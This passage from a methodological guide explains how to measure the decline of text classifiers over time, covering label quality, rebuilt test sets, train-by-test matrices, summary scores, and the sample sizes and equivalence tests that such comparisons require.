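The larger problem for a test over time is that symbols go out of fashion. In 2013 ":)" was the most common positive symbol in the collection. By 2019 it was no longer in the top five, while ":(" was still second among the negative ones. The share of positive tweets fell over the same years in most of the seven languages. Yin and colleagues attribute this drop to the decline of positive emoticons, so it is not evidence that Twitter users had become gloomier.

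Human labels are imperfect too. For LongEval, five paid workers labelled each of 4,032 tweets as positive, neutral or negative. All five agreed on only 8.5% of the tweets, and on 22.5% the winning label had just two votes. Using emojis instead of people to label tweets may also affect how large the decline appears. The F1 of the organisers' baseline classifier fell from 78.8 on 2016 tweets to 76.1 on 2018 tweets with emoji labels, and from 74.6 to 68.4 with human labels. But the emoji-labelled and human-labelled sets contained different tweets, and with about 900 to 1,300 in each set, chance could easily explain why one drop was larger.

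Using a model is the cheapest way to label a large collection. *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) describes how the next year's LongEval drew on 15.8 million tweets about climate change that a BERT model had sorted into believers, deniers and neutral. The organisers trained classifiers on these labels but had five people label each test tweet. This was sensible because if a model also labels the test set, and both it and the classifier label "this album is sick" as negative, the test counts their shared mistake as a correct answer.

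### Labelling both periods in one round

Annotators should receive the earlier and later texts shuffled together, so that if they grow tired or become stricter, this affects both periods equally. A tester who already has a labelled earlier set should mix some of it into the new round. Liu and Ritter did this with their news articles, and their new labels for the 1996 texts matched the original ones with an F1 of 95.5. The later set therefore probably follows nearly the same standard as the earlier one, although different people labelled the two sets about two decades apart.

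Names in old text are easy to label later, because a person's name in 1996 is still a person's name. Sentiment is harder, because hindsight can change how annotators read a text. Someone who wrote "2020 is going to be my year!" in December 2019 was cheerful, but an annotator who remembers the pandemic may read it as a bitter joke. Such errors lower the score on the earlier set and can hide a real decline. Annotators also sometimes fail to recognise an old reference and mark a heartfelt post as neutral. Showing them the date and asking what the writer meant at the time should reduce both kinds of error, but it also tells them which period each text belongs to. A tester can have a few hundred texts labelled both with and without dates to see whether the labels change. Reporting agreement between annotators separately for each period also helps, since lower agreement on one set suggests noisier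 labels there.

To find out whether language change harms the classifier, the tester should give both sets the same mix of labels, because a change in the mix will change the score by itself. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa and colleagues used the same number of texts and the same label mix for every year: half positive and half negative for tweets and book reviews, and 77% to 23% for tweets supporting or opposing gender equality. To find out how well the classifier will work in practice, the tester should keep each period's natural mix. The most flexible approach is to collect and label a natural sample from each period, then draw subsets with matching label mixes.

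Balancing should come after the final labelling. The LongEval organisers balanced positive and negative tweets by their emoji labels, but human annotators then found 1,874 positive, 1,417 negative and 741 neutral tweets. If emoji labels are less reliable in one period than in the other, test sets balanced by those labels will have different mixes of sentiment.

### What rebuilt test sets have shown

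Three groups of researchers have rebuilt well-known test sets by the original recipe. Their results show how large the effect of the recipe can be, and how to tell it apart from the effect of time. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a classifier's error rates on an old and a new test set into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the larger populations they come from. The first part is the advantage that models gain on S when researchers spend years choosing the ones that score best on it. The second is a real difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error. A test over time is meant to measure the second part, but that part includes the effects of both the passage of time and any change in how the test sets were collected and labelled.

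Recht and colleagues could rule out chance as the reason for lower accuracy on their new ImageNet test set, because with 10,000 photographs chance moves accuracy by only about one point. Years of tuning on the old test set were also an unlikely cause. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but each point that models had gained on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was how the photographs were selected. The original team had kept photographs that most annotators matched to the right label, and Recht and colleagues tried three versions of this rule on the same pool of candidates. When annotators had picked the chosen photographs 73% of the time on average, close to the 71% for the originals, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The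 selection rule alone therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets had correct labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the 11.7-point drop they examined to a flaw in how the new photographs were matched to the old ones. Some of the new photographs had matched only because the ten or so annotators who judged them happened to be generous. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 annotators, the annotators picked the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correction for this flaw, about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Matching old and new tweets on a noisy measure, such as how clearly positive three annotators found them, can introduce the same bias.

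A rebuilt test set can also give almost the same scores as the original. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a passage. They took new Wikipedia articles from the original list, in the versions online around SQuAD's release in June 2016, and gave crowd workers the same instructions and nearly the same procedure. Across more than 100 models, F1 on the new set differed from F1 on the original by only 1.5 points on average.

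After checking the recipe in this way, Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the passages. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The newspaper articles were from 2015 and the Reddit posts from January 2016, so time explains little of these drops. Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, and their scores fell by at most 3 points, so the new passages were not much harder in themselves. A human score for each period would be just as useful in a sentiment test.

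Of the three studies, only Liu and Ritter's used test data from a later period. The standard test set for name tagging, CoNLL-2003, consists almost entirely of Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 1996, so they collected Reuters articles from the same three days of 2020 and matched the total number of words. They trained more than 20 models on the original 1990s training data. Compared with the original test set, F1 on the 2020 set ranged from 20% lower for an older kind of neural network to about 1% higher for several models based on RoBERTa.

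To check whether the drop in scores came from two decades of tuning on the old test set, they shuffled the original collection and split it into new training and test sets. Almost all the models that had scored worse on the 2020 articles did at least as well on the new test set as on the original one, so tuning was probably not the cause. However, they reshuffled only once, and the resulting test set may have been easy.

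They also varied the age of the pre-training text. ELMo, a language model from 2018, lost 5.7% when its pre-training text came from 2007–2011 and only 1.4% when it came from 2016–2019. Nearly all of the improvement came from a better score on the 2020 articles, as expected if time was the cause. For a similar model, Flair, the loss shrank from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of that came from a worse score on the 1996 articles, and a smaller gap between periods is an improvement only if the later score has risen.

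Researchers with an old test set can combine these methods by building two new sets, one from the original period and one from a later period, and collecting and labelling both in the same way. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores 85 on the original set of 2016 tweets, 81 on a new set of 2016 tweets, and 79 on a new set of 2025 tweets. Four of the six lost points then come from the change in how the tweets were collected and labelled, and only two from the nine-year gap.

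## Choosing the comparison and the score

A tester who has matched test sets from several periods can run one classifier on all of them, or run classifiers trained on labels of different ages on one of them. The two comparisons measure different things, and their results can seem to contradict each other. The train-by-test matrix below shows how, using invented scores. Each row is a classifier trained on labels from a single year, and all three classifiers have the same number of training texts.

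| Year of the training labels | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| 2021 | – | 83 | 84 |
| 2022 | – | – | 86 |

The top row follows one fixed classifier through time. Its score rises by a point a year, so it does not deteriorate. The last column compares three classifiers on the same 2022 texts, where the 2020 classifier scores four points below the one with fresh labels. This gap is the adaptation gain. Someone who looked only at the row would miss it and leave the classifier alone. Without the row, the gap could be mistaken for decay, even though the 2020 classifier's own highest score was in 2022.

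Simple arithmetic links the two comparisons. Let M(i, j) stand for the score of a classifier trained on year i and tested on year j:

M(2020, 2022) − M(2020, 2020) = [M(2022, 2022) − M(2020, 2020)] − [M(2022, 2022) − M(2020, 2022)]

82 − 80 = (86 − 80) − (86 − 82)

The first bracket is the 2022 score of a classifier with fresh labels minus the 2020 score of one with fresh labels. It mostly reflects how much easier the later texts are, though better training labels could also contribute. The second bracket is the adaptation gain. In this example the later texts are so much easier that the old classifier's score rises by two points despite its old labels. In Ovcharov's study of Ukrainian court decisions, the later cases were harder, which lowered the score by about 7 points, and the old labels lowered it by another 13.

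### Fixed classifier or fixed test set?

Luu and colleagues kept the test set fixed because test sets from different periods may not be equally difficult. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, makes the same argument with photographs of wheat fields. A model is trained to find the heads of wheat plants in pictures from Europe and then tested on pictures from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so even a model trained in North America might score lower there. The fair comparison is between two models tested on the same North American pictures, where a model trained on European pictures scored 49.6 and one trained on a mixture scored 63.3. Thomas and colleagues correct for difficulty in the same way. They subtract the prediction error of a language model trained on the test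 year from the error of one trained on another year.

Agarwal and Nenkova agree that a fixed test set measures the benefit of newer labels. Their objection is that it can't show whether a model gets worse, because it tests each model only once. A single test year may also be unusual. They therefore trained a model on each period and tested it on all later ones, a design they adapted from Huang and Paul (2018). Here are their F1 scores for models built on RoBERTa that mark names in tweets:

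| Year of the training labels | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | – | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | – | – | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 80.0 |

From 2018 to 2019, all four models with a score for both years gain about ten points. Nobody retrained them in between, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier for them. That one column decides the result. The average change since each model's first test is +3.2 points with the 2019 tweets and −0.5 without them. (Agarwal and Nenkova did not find the +3.2 statistically significant.)

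This is good evidence for Luu and colleagues' worry about difficulty, but the problem shows only in the full matrix. A tester with only the top row would have seen one model suddenly improve and might have looked for the cause in the model. A tester also can't measure a test set's difficulty once and subtract it from every model's score, because the effect differs between models. Those built on GloVe, an older method that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, gained only 1.4 to 3.0 points on the same 2019 tweets.

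Which comparison matters more depends on the decision. A company that has promised its customers a certain error rate needs to follow the fixed classifier, because errors caused by harder texts count towards that rate too. A company deciding whether to pay for new labels needs the fixed test set. The full matrix serves both but requires enough labelled text in every period to train a classifier. With less labelled text, three scores still give most of the benefit and are all that the arithmetic above requires: the old classifier on old text, the old classifier on new text, and a new classifier on new text.

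### Summary scores

A matrix with six or more periods is hard to take in, so most studies boil it down to a few numbers. Agarwal and Nenkova use two. Their deterioration score (DS) is the average change in a fixed classifier's score from one test period to the next. Their adaptation score (AS) is the average change on a fixed test set from one training period to the next:

DS = average of M(i, j+1) − M(i, j)

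AS = average of M(i+1, j) − M(i, j)

The invented matrix has three steps to the right (80 to 81, 81 to 82 and 83 to 84) and three steps down (81 to 83, 82 to 84 and 84 to 86), which gives a DS of +1 and an AS of +2. Agarwal and Nenkova left out the same-year cells because their smallest collection had too little data for same-year tests. Without those cells, the invented matrix would have only one step of each kind, but the DS and AS would be the same.

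The steps along a row add up to the last score minus the first, so the scores in between cancel out. Agarwal and Nenkova also report anchored versions of DS and AS, which they consider more stable. These measure every change from the earliest available score. On the invented matrix, the anchored DS is (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 = +1.3 and the anchored AS is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3 = +2.7. However, an unusually low first score makes every later score look like an improvement.

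Luu and colleagues' TD score, short for "temporal degradation", is the slope that the comparison of eight tasks above relied on. They fit a separate line for each test period. On the invented 2022 test set, their modified difference D is −4, −2 and 0 for labels from 2020, 2021 and 2022. With t′ for the training year and bars for averages, the slope is

Σ (t′ − t̄)(D − D̄) / Σ (t′ − t̄)² = [(−1)(−2) + (0)(0) + (1)(2)] / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2

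The 2021 test set also gives a slope of 2, though from only two scores, and the 2020 test set has a single score and so no slope. The TD score is therefore 2 points per year, even though no classifier in the matrix degrades. Despite its name, the TD score measures how much worse classifiers do when trained on older labels instead of newer ones.

Luu and colleagues take the absolute value of each slope before averaging, so a test period on which older training data did better would also raise the score, and noise alone produces a small positive number. The 0.26 for Yelp stars may be only noise. They also fit one line through training data from before and after the test period, which assumes that a year's gap lowers performance equally in both directions. Thomas and colleagues found that their language models' performance fell more when the training text was older than the test text, which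 is the case that matters for a classifier in use.

Alkhalifa and colleagues average the macro-F1 scores at each temporal gap, which they define as the test year minus the training year. The invented matrix gives 83 at a gap of zero, 82.5 at one year and 82 at two years. This slow decline comes entirely from which classifiers are in each average. The strong 2022 classifier counts only at gap zero, and the weak 2020 classifier is the only one at a gap of two years. Alkhalifa and colleagues point out that larger gaps have fewer test sets, but not that this can create a trend by itself.

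The cure is to keep either the classifiers or the test sets the same at every gap:

| What stays the same | Average at gap 0 | Average at gap 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all available scores) | 83.0 | 82.5 | −0.5 |
| The 2020 and 2021 classifiers | 81.5 | 82.5 | +1.0 |
| The 2021 and 2022 test sets | 84.5 | 82.5 | −2.0 |

The change equals the deterioration score when the classifiers stay the same, and the adaptation score with its sign reversed when the test sets stay the same. The plain average by gap mixes the two.

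The "decay" in *Drift Happens* has the same flaw. It is the average of the same-period scores minus the average of all the later-period scores, and a positive value is supposed to mean a loss. Here it is 83 − 82.3 = 0.7. *Drift Happens* also computes decay one row at a time, which solves the problem. The 2020 classifier then has a decay of 80 − 81.5 = −1.5, which is a gain.

LongEval judged its contestants by macro-F1 and by relative performance drop:

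RPD = (later score − same-period score) / same-period score

The 2020 classifier's RPD in 2022 is (82 − 80) / 80 = +2.5%. RPD should never be reported alone, because a poor classifier can easily be stable. One that scores 60 in both periods has an RPD of zero, while one that falls from 85 to 80 has an RPD of −5.9% but still scores 20 points higher on the later text.

An average over later periods can also hide a bad period. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) therefore report the worst period as well as the average in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of photographs, medical records, headlines and paper titles. They also offer a second version of the test that trains on each period in turn and tests only a few periods ahead, which is more realistic for anyone who retrains often. They found an average drop of 20%, but this is weak evidence about tasks in general because they accepted only datasets on which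 performance fell substantially.

Readers who compare studies should check the signs. For the same invented matrix, bad news for an old classifier would be a minus in some scores and a plus in others:

| Score | Value on the invented matrix | Sign that means bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score | +1.0 | Minus: the fixed classifier got worse |
| Adaptation score | +2.0 | Plus: newer labels would have done better |
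| TD score | 2.0 | Always positive, and higher is worse |
| Decay over the whole matrix | +0.7 | Plus: later scores are lower on average |
| RPD of the 2020 classifier in 2022 | +2.5% | Minus: the fixed classifier got worse |

### In-time and out-of-time training

Few testers have enough recent labels to train a whole classifier on the test period. The in-time and out-of-time design of Ushio and Camacho-Collados makes do with fewer. The out-of-time classifier trains on the older tweets only. For the in-time classifier, Ushio and Camacho-Collados proceed as follows:

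1. Split the test set at random into four parts and hold one part back.
2. Pool the other three parts with the older training tweets.
3. Draw from this pool as many tweets as the older training set contains, and train on them.
4. Test on the part held back.
5. Repeat with three random draws for each of the four parts, and average the scores.

Both classifiers are trained on the same number of tweets and tested on the same tweets, so neither the amount of training data nor the difficulty of the test can explain a difference between them. *WILDS* uses the same idea, which it calls "mixed-to-test", and warns that it may underestimate how well a model trained only on data from the test period could perform, since a model trained on a mixture has to fit both kinds of data.

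The size of the understatement depends on the share of in-time training tweets that come from the test period. For sentiment, Ushio and Camacho-Collados had 5,000 older tweets and 1,344 test tweets. Three quarters of the test set is 1,008 tweets, so on average 1,008 / 6,008, or 17%, of the in-time training tweets came from the test period. By the same calculation, the share was 22% for topic classification, 31% for marking names, 32% for hate speech and 46% for telling apart the possible meanings of a name.

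Sentiment and topic, the two tasks they found to be fairly stable, also have the smallest shares of new examples. In the invented matrix, fully new labels added four points. If the benefit grew in proportion to the share of new labels, a 17% share would add only 0.7 points, which is easy to miss. The first few hundred new examples may well help more than proportionally, but a small difference between in-time and out-of-time scores is still weak evidence that new labels would not help.

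### Controls

Two rows of a matrix should differ only in the age of their labels. The amount of training data is the easiest thing to get wrong. Agarwal and Nenkova cut every period's data down to the size of the smallest. *Drift Happens* instead trains each model on everything up to a certain date, as a company would probably do when it retrains. That is a reasonable way to predict how well a retrained model will do, but if the 2020 classifier in the invented matrix had learned from one year of labels and the 2022 classifier from three, some of the 2022 classifier's four-point lead could be due to the extra data.

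The labelled texts set aside for choosing a model's settings and deciding when to stop training should come from the training period, because nobody who deploys a classifier has labelled examples from next year. Agarwal and Nenkova reserved 20% of each training period for this. They criticise several earlier studies for using texts from the test year, which in their own trials could exaggerate the adaptation gain. The gaps in *WILDS*, by contrast, are slightly too small by its own account, because it chose the settings on data that differed from the training data and reused them for the mixed-to-test models.

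Scores also vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning, even when the model and training examples are the same. Agarwal and Nenkova averaged three runs per cell and computed their summary scores separately for each run to check that their sign stayed the same.

They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a set of differences tend to fall on one side of zero, to decide whether a trend was significant. Six periods give ten differences. The test treats these as independent, but many share a score, so a significant result is weaker evidence than it appears.

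The score must suit the mix of labels. In the earlier example of a classifier that kept its error rates while negative reviews became rarer, macro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Recall averaged over the two classes would have been (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 in both years. If the test sets keep their natural mix, reporting average recall next to macro-F1 is useful because a change in the label mix alone can't lower both.

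The mix of labels in the training data also matters. In Ushio and Camacho-Collados's hate speech data, the in-time training sets contained a larger share of hateful tweets than the out-of-time set. When they gave both sets the same mix, the average relative gain in accuracy from in-time training fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. They matched the mixes by discarding in-time training tweets, so the smaller training sets may account for some of the difference between the two gains.

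## How far apart and how large the test sets must be

A classifier can look stable because its test sets were too close together in time for much to change, or too small to show the change. A shorter gap between test sets leaves a smaller drop in performance, which takes more texts to detect.

### How many texts a short gap requires

Suppose a classifier labels 85% of texts correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test set as a random draw from all the texts that could have been in it. The measured accuracy then has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

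standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) = 0.0113

Comparing an earlier test set with a later one combines two such errors, giving √(0.0113² + 0.0113²) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 3.1 points. If accuracy is 85% on 1,000 earlier texts and 83% on 1,000 later ones, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1.

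To plan a test, a tester also needs its power, the probability that it detects a drop that is really there. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a true drop of d, each set then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / d²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5% and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. If accuracy falls by a steady point a year, the formula gives these sizes:

| Gap between the sets | True drop | Texts needed in each set |
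|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5 points | 80,000 |
| One year | 1 point | 20,000 |
| Two years | 2 points | 5,000 |
| Five years | 5 points | 800 |

Because the formula squares the drop, halving the gap from a year to six months quadruples the number of texts.

Few published test sets are this large. The German railway collection has 2,566 messages in its earlier test set and 1,842 in its later one, and the midpoints of the two periods are about a year apart. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two sets is 2.4 points. If the true drop were 1 point, a significance test would detect it about one time in eight.

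Small test sets can also exaggerate the size of a drop. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when a test has low power, its significant results tend to overstate the true effect. With 1,000 texts per set, only a measured drop of more than 3.1 points is significant. If the true drop is 1 point, any significant measured drop will therefore be at least three times as large.

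The formula assumes that the texts are independent, which is wrong if one user wrote 20 of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The formula also applies only to accuracy. Macro-F1 usually needs more texts because rare classes count as much as common ones. If 6% of messages are positive, a set of 1,000 contains 60 of them, and if the classifier finds a third of those, the 95% margin on its recall for that class is 12 points. To estimate the margin for macro-F1, a tester can resample each test set with replacement a thousand times and measure how much the difference in scores varies.

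### What else a short gap can hide

A test set from two months after the training period isn't informative about the next two years, however many texts are labelled. It is close to a second synchronic test set, because mostly the same products are on sale and many of the same people are posting about them. A classifier that has learned that reviews of one unpopular phone are usually negative still benefits from that pattern, but it won't once people stop reviewing the phone.

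Slow changes also take time to build up. For this reason, Alkhalifa and colleagues used one-year steps instead of weeks or months, and would have considered longer ones if their data had allowed it. When Agarwal and Nenkova used a RoBERTa model to sort news articles by section, F1 fell by an average of 1.1 points from one three-year period to the next, but by an average of 3.7 points when they measured every change from the first test period.

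A classifier may hold up on later text only because no sudden change has happened yet. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, trained classifiers to label tweets as positive, neutral or negative about vaccines. Each classifier was trained on 1,600 tweets written over 360 days and tested on tweets from every later 90-day period. The macro-F1 of the first classifier, trained on tweets up to the summer of 2018, soon fell to 5% to 10% below its starting value. It returned to that value by autumn 2019, then dropped to about 20% below it in early 2020, as the pandemic began.

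Testing at one later date is not enough. Someone who tested this classifier only in autumn 2019, more than a year after training, would have called it stable. The exact size of the later drop is uncertain because each test set had only 150 tweets, although Müller and Salathé repeated the sampling 50 times. Agreement between annotators also fell in 2020, from a Fleiss' kappa of almost 0.45 to 0.36, so noisier labels may explain part of the drop.

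### Events and seasons

A short gap can also make drift look much faster than it is. In *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could tell whether a tweet was about Hurricane Sandy, using about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around the storm's arrival in New York in 2012. A BERT model trained on the first half of the period scored an F1 of 81.2 on tweets from the second half. A model trained on the same amount of data from both halves scored 87.7 on the same tweets.

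The 6.5-point loss can't be converted to a yearly rate. The midpoints of the two halves are only about eight and a half days apart, so the same rate over a year would give an impossible loss of around 280 points. The loss came from one abrupt change in what people were writing about, and a test a year later might have found a similar loss or none. The average loss was 4.4 points in a collection covering 26 other disasters and 4.1 points in one covering 19.

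Seasons can have a similar effect. Huang and Paul (2018), in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*, trained word-count classifiers on reviews from each quarter of the year, pooled over many years, and tested them on every quarter. On Amazon music reviews, F1 was about 3.5 points lower when the training and test quarters differed. On Yelp hotel reviews, a mismatch made almost no difference.

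The Amazon result may not be a seasonal effect. The loss was about the same for every pair of quarters, and Huang and Paul saw little change in the topics of the music reviews over the year. Near-identical reviews in the training and test data from the same quarter could produce the same pattern. Using the same months of different years is still safer and takes no extra work. A six-month gap is the worst choice because it compares July with January.

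Labelling more texts from the same few weeks doesn't reduce the error caused by month-to-month variation in accuracy. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, apart from any long-term trend. The difference in accuracy between two months then has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however many texts are labelled from each. If each test set covers twelve months, and the months vary independently, the standard error from this variation falls to 0.4 points.

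### Two models on the same texts

A comparison between two models needs fewer texts if both label the same ones. Some texts are easy and some are hard, and that affects both models alike. Only the texts that exactly one of them gets right show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the share of such texts, p, to work out the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. Turned round to give the number of texts, the calculation is

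n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / d²

If two classifiers with 85% accuracy made unrelated errors, exactly one of them would be right on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the texts. By the formula, detecting a difference of 1 point would then take 20,000 texts, as before. But two versions of the same model make many of the same errors. If exactly one is right on 10% of the texts, about 7,800 texts are enough, and if the share is 5%, about 3,900 are enough.

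Card and colleagues estimated the smallest difference in accuracy that SST-2, a sentiment test of 1,821 sentences from film reviews, could reliably detect. The best model at the time had an accuracy of 97.2%. A new model would have had to beat it by about 1.0 point for a paired test, which scores both models on the same sentences, to have 80% power. With separate test sets of that size, the required gain would have been about 1.5 points. The reported improvements on SST-2 averaged only 0.6 points, so even a paired test was too small to detect most of them reliably.

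A prompted model can label the same text differently from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) combines pairing with averaging over repeated answers, which makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

Pairing helps to measure the adaptation gain, because the classifiers trained on old and new labels are tested on the same later texts. It doesn't help to measure the deterioration of one fixed classifier, because that means comparing its scores on different texts, such as tweets from 2020 and tweets from 2025. A tester with 5,000 later texts may therefore be able to show that new labels would raise the score by a point, but not that the old classifier's score has fallen by a point.

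### Ruling out a drop that matters

A statistically insignificant difference between a classifier's two scores does not show that the classifier is stable, though people often conclude that it does. With 1,000 texts per set, a true drop of 2 points goes undetected about three times out of four. Smaller sets miss such drops more often, which makes classifiers look more stable.

Equivalence testing avoids this by requiring evidence that the difference is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether they can reject effects at least that large. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a simple way to do this. The tester fixes a margin before the experiment and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference.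 If the whole interval lies within that margin of zero, the two scores are equivalent for practical purposes, with a 5% risk of error.

For a classifier over time, usually only the lower end matters, because nobody minds if the score rises. Take a largest acceptable drop of 2 points and measured accuracies of 85.0% on the earlier set and 84.5% on the later one:

| Texts in each set | 90% interval for the change | Conclusion |
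|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.1 to +2.1 points | A drop of more than 2 points is still possible |
| 5,000 | −1.7 to +0.7 points | The drop is smaller than 2 points |

Neither result is significant in the ordinary sense, but only the second is evidence of stability. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same caution to deployed classifiers, using a one-sided test that returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". A test with too little data therefore can't approve a classifier by default.

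If accuracy has not changed, ruling out a 2-point drop with 80% power takes about 4,000 texts per test set. If accuracy has fallen by 1 point, it takes about 16,000, because the true drop is then only 1 point from the 2-point limit. The limit should be based on the costs of error. For a company that classifies 100,000 reviews a month, a 2-point drop means 2,000 more wrong labels a month, which it can compare with the price of new training data. The company needs to set the limit before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to choose one that the classifier happens to meet.

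Adding test texts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. That variation matters for a general claim that a method is stable, but not to a company that only wants to know whether its one trained classifier still works. Knopov and Shvai reconsidered an experiment with two runs of each of two training methods, whose average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With an equivalence margin of 0.01, the design had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were equivalent. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of doing so would have required twelve runs of each.

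### What happens over one to eight years

The arithmetic assumes a steady decline, which real data may not show. The broadest recent evidence on how the effect of time grows over longer gaps comes from an October 2026 study by Thomas and colleagues. They first looked for changes in three large collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024).

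In all three collections, documents became longer and easier to compress. Their topics, parts of speech and average meaning also moved further from those of 2013 almost every year, with meaning measured by language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. By this last measure, the drift within a single collection grew to about the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

The mix of topics shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites, so the trends don't only reflect changes in how people write. Text written by chatbots probably contributed after 2022, but the trends had started long before.

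Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, always using 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss in performance compared with a model trained on the test year itself grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It was greater when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

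One likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, while nobody in 2015 wrote about the pandemic. The dates may also contribute, because they record when Common Crawl collected a page. A page collected in 2020 can be much older, so a model trained on a later year has also been trained on some earlier text. A tester who trains on new labels and tests on old text because it is easier to find may therefore underestimate the loss on later text.

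In the last part of the study, Thomas and colleagues examined how quickly a test result goes out of date. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families on 12 dated sets of tasks. Six of the models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so they were counted twice, for a total of 19. For each model and task, the researchers used the score from one year to predict the score from a later year. Large errors became more common at every step as the lag grew from 1 to 8 years.

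They did the same by month for the ten sets with good enough dates. The prediction error rose smoothly as the lag grew from 1 to 48 months. The largest errors grew the most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 points. They found no age at which a score suddenly stopped being useful.

Improved performance can also cause a large prediction error, so such an error does not necessarily mean a decline. Much of the test data is also older than the models, so the result mostly reflects changes in the tasks rather than models falling behind. It still gives an idea of how much scores vary. Even the previous year's score, used as the prediction, was off by 2.0 points on average. Most of the sets have at least 5,000 examples a year, so random variation in which examples were chosen explains only part of this error. A 2-point drop between two single years would be unremarkable on such tasks.

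None of the 12 sets measures sentiment. They cover biomedical and news questions, financial questions that require calculations from company reports, scientific and legal citations, software vulnerabilities, patents, the subjects of research papers, and three tasks on medical abstracts. The study is good evidence that the effects of time tend to build up gradually, but testers can't use it to estimate how many points a year a sentiment classifier will lose.

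### Choosing the gaps

The longest gap between the training and test texts should be at least as long as the classifier will be in use before it gets new labels. A tester with an archive of reviews can test this without waiting for years, for example by training a classifier on texts from 2021 and testing it on texts from 2022 to 2025.

A shorter gap between test sets also requires a stricter limit on the drop. A company that can accept losing 1 point a year can allow 2 points over two years, and ruling out a 2-point drop takes a quarter as many texts as ruling out a 1-point drop. Each test set should cover a whole year, or at least the same months as the others.

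There should be at least three later dates, because a single one can't distinguish between patterns like these:

| Pattern | Training period | 1 year later | 2 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 85 | 84 | 83 | 81 |
| Sudden lasting change | 85 | 85 | 81 | 81 |
| Temporary disturbance | 85 | 81 | 85 | 85 |

The third classifier would look worst in a test after one year, though it is the only one that works as well after four years as it did at the start. If they were tested only after four years, the first two would look equally bad, even though one has been getting steadily worse and the other has been stable since its one bad year.

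A tester with 20,000 labelled texts could use 5,000 from each of the four periods. The difference between each later score and the first would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. Using 10,000 texts from each of only two periods would reduce the margin to 1.0 point, but the tester could not tell which row of the table the classifier belongs to.

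## Separating the age of the pre-training text from the age of the labels

A stable score on later texts may be too optimistic if pre-training already covered their period, because a classifier in use has to read text newer than its pre-training data. The score may still be accurate if sentiment hardly depends on knowing the latest slang, products and events. To find out, a tester has to know the dates of the pre-training text as well as those of the labels.

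### Tabulating the dates

A table like this one, with a row for each pairing of a model and a later test set, shows where the problem arises:

| Model | Latest pre-training text | Later test texts | Test texts newer than the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 2014 | Amazon reviews, 2016–2018 | Yes |
| RoBERTa | February 2019 | Amazon reviews, 2016–2018 | No |
| RoBERTa | February 2019 | LongEval tweets, 2018 | No |
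| RoBERTa | February 2019 | LongEval tweets, 2021 | Yes |

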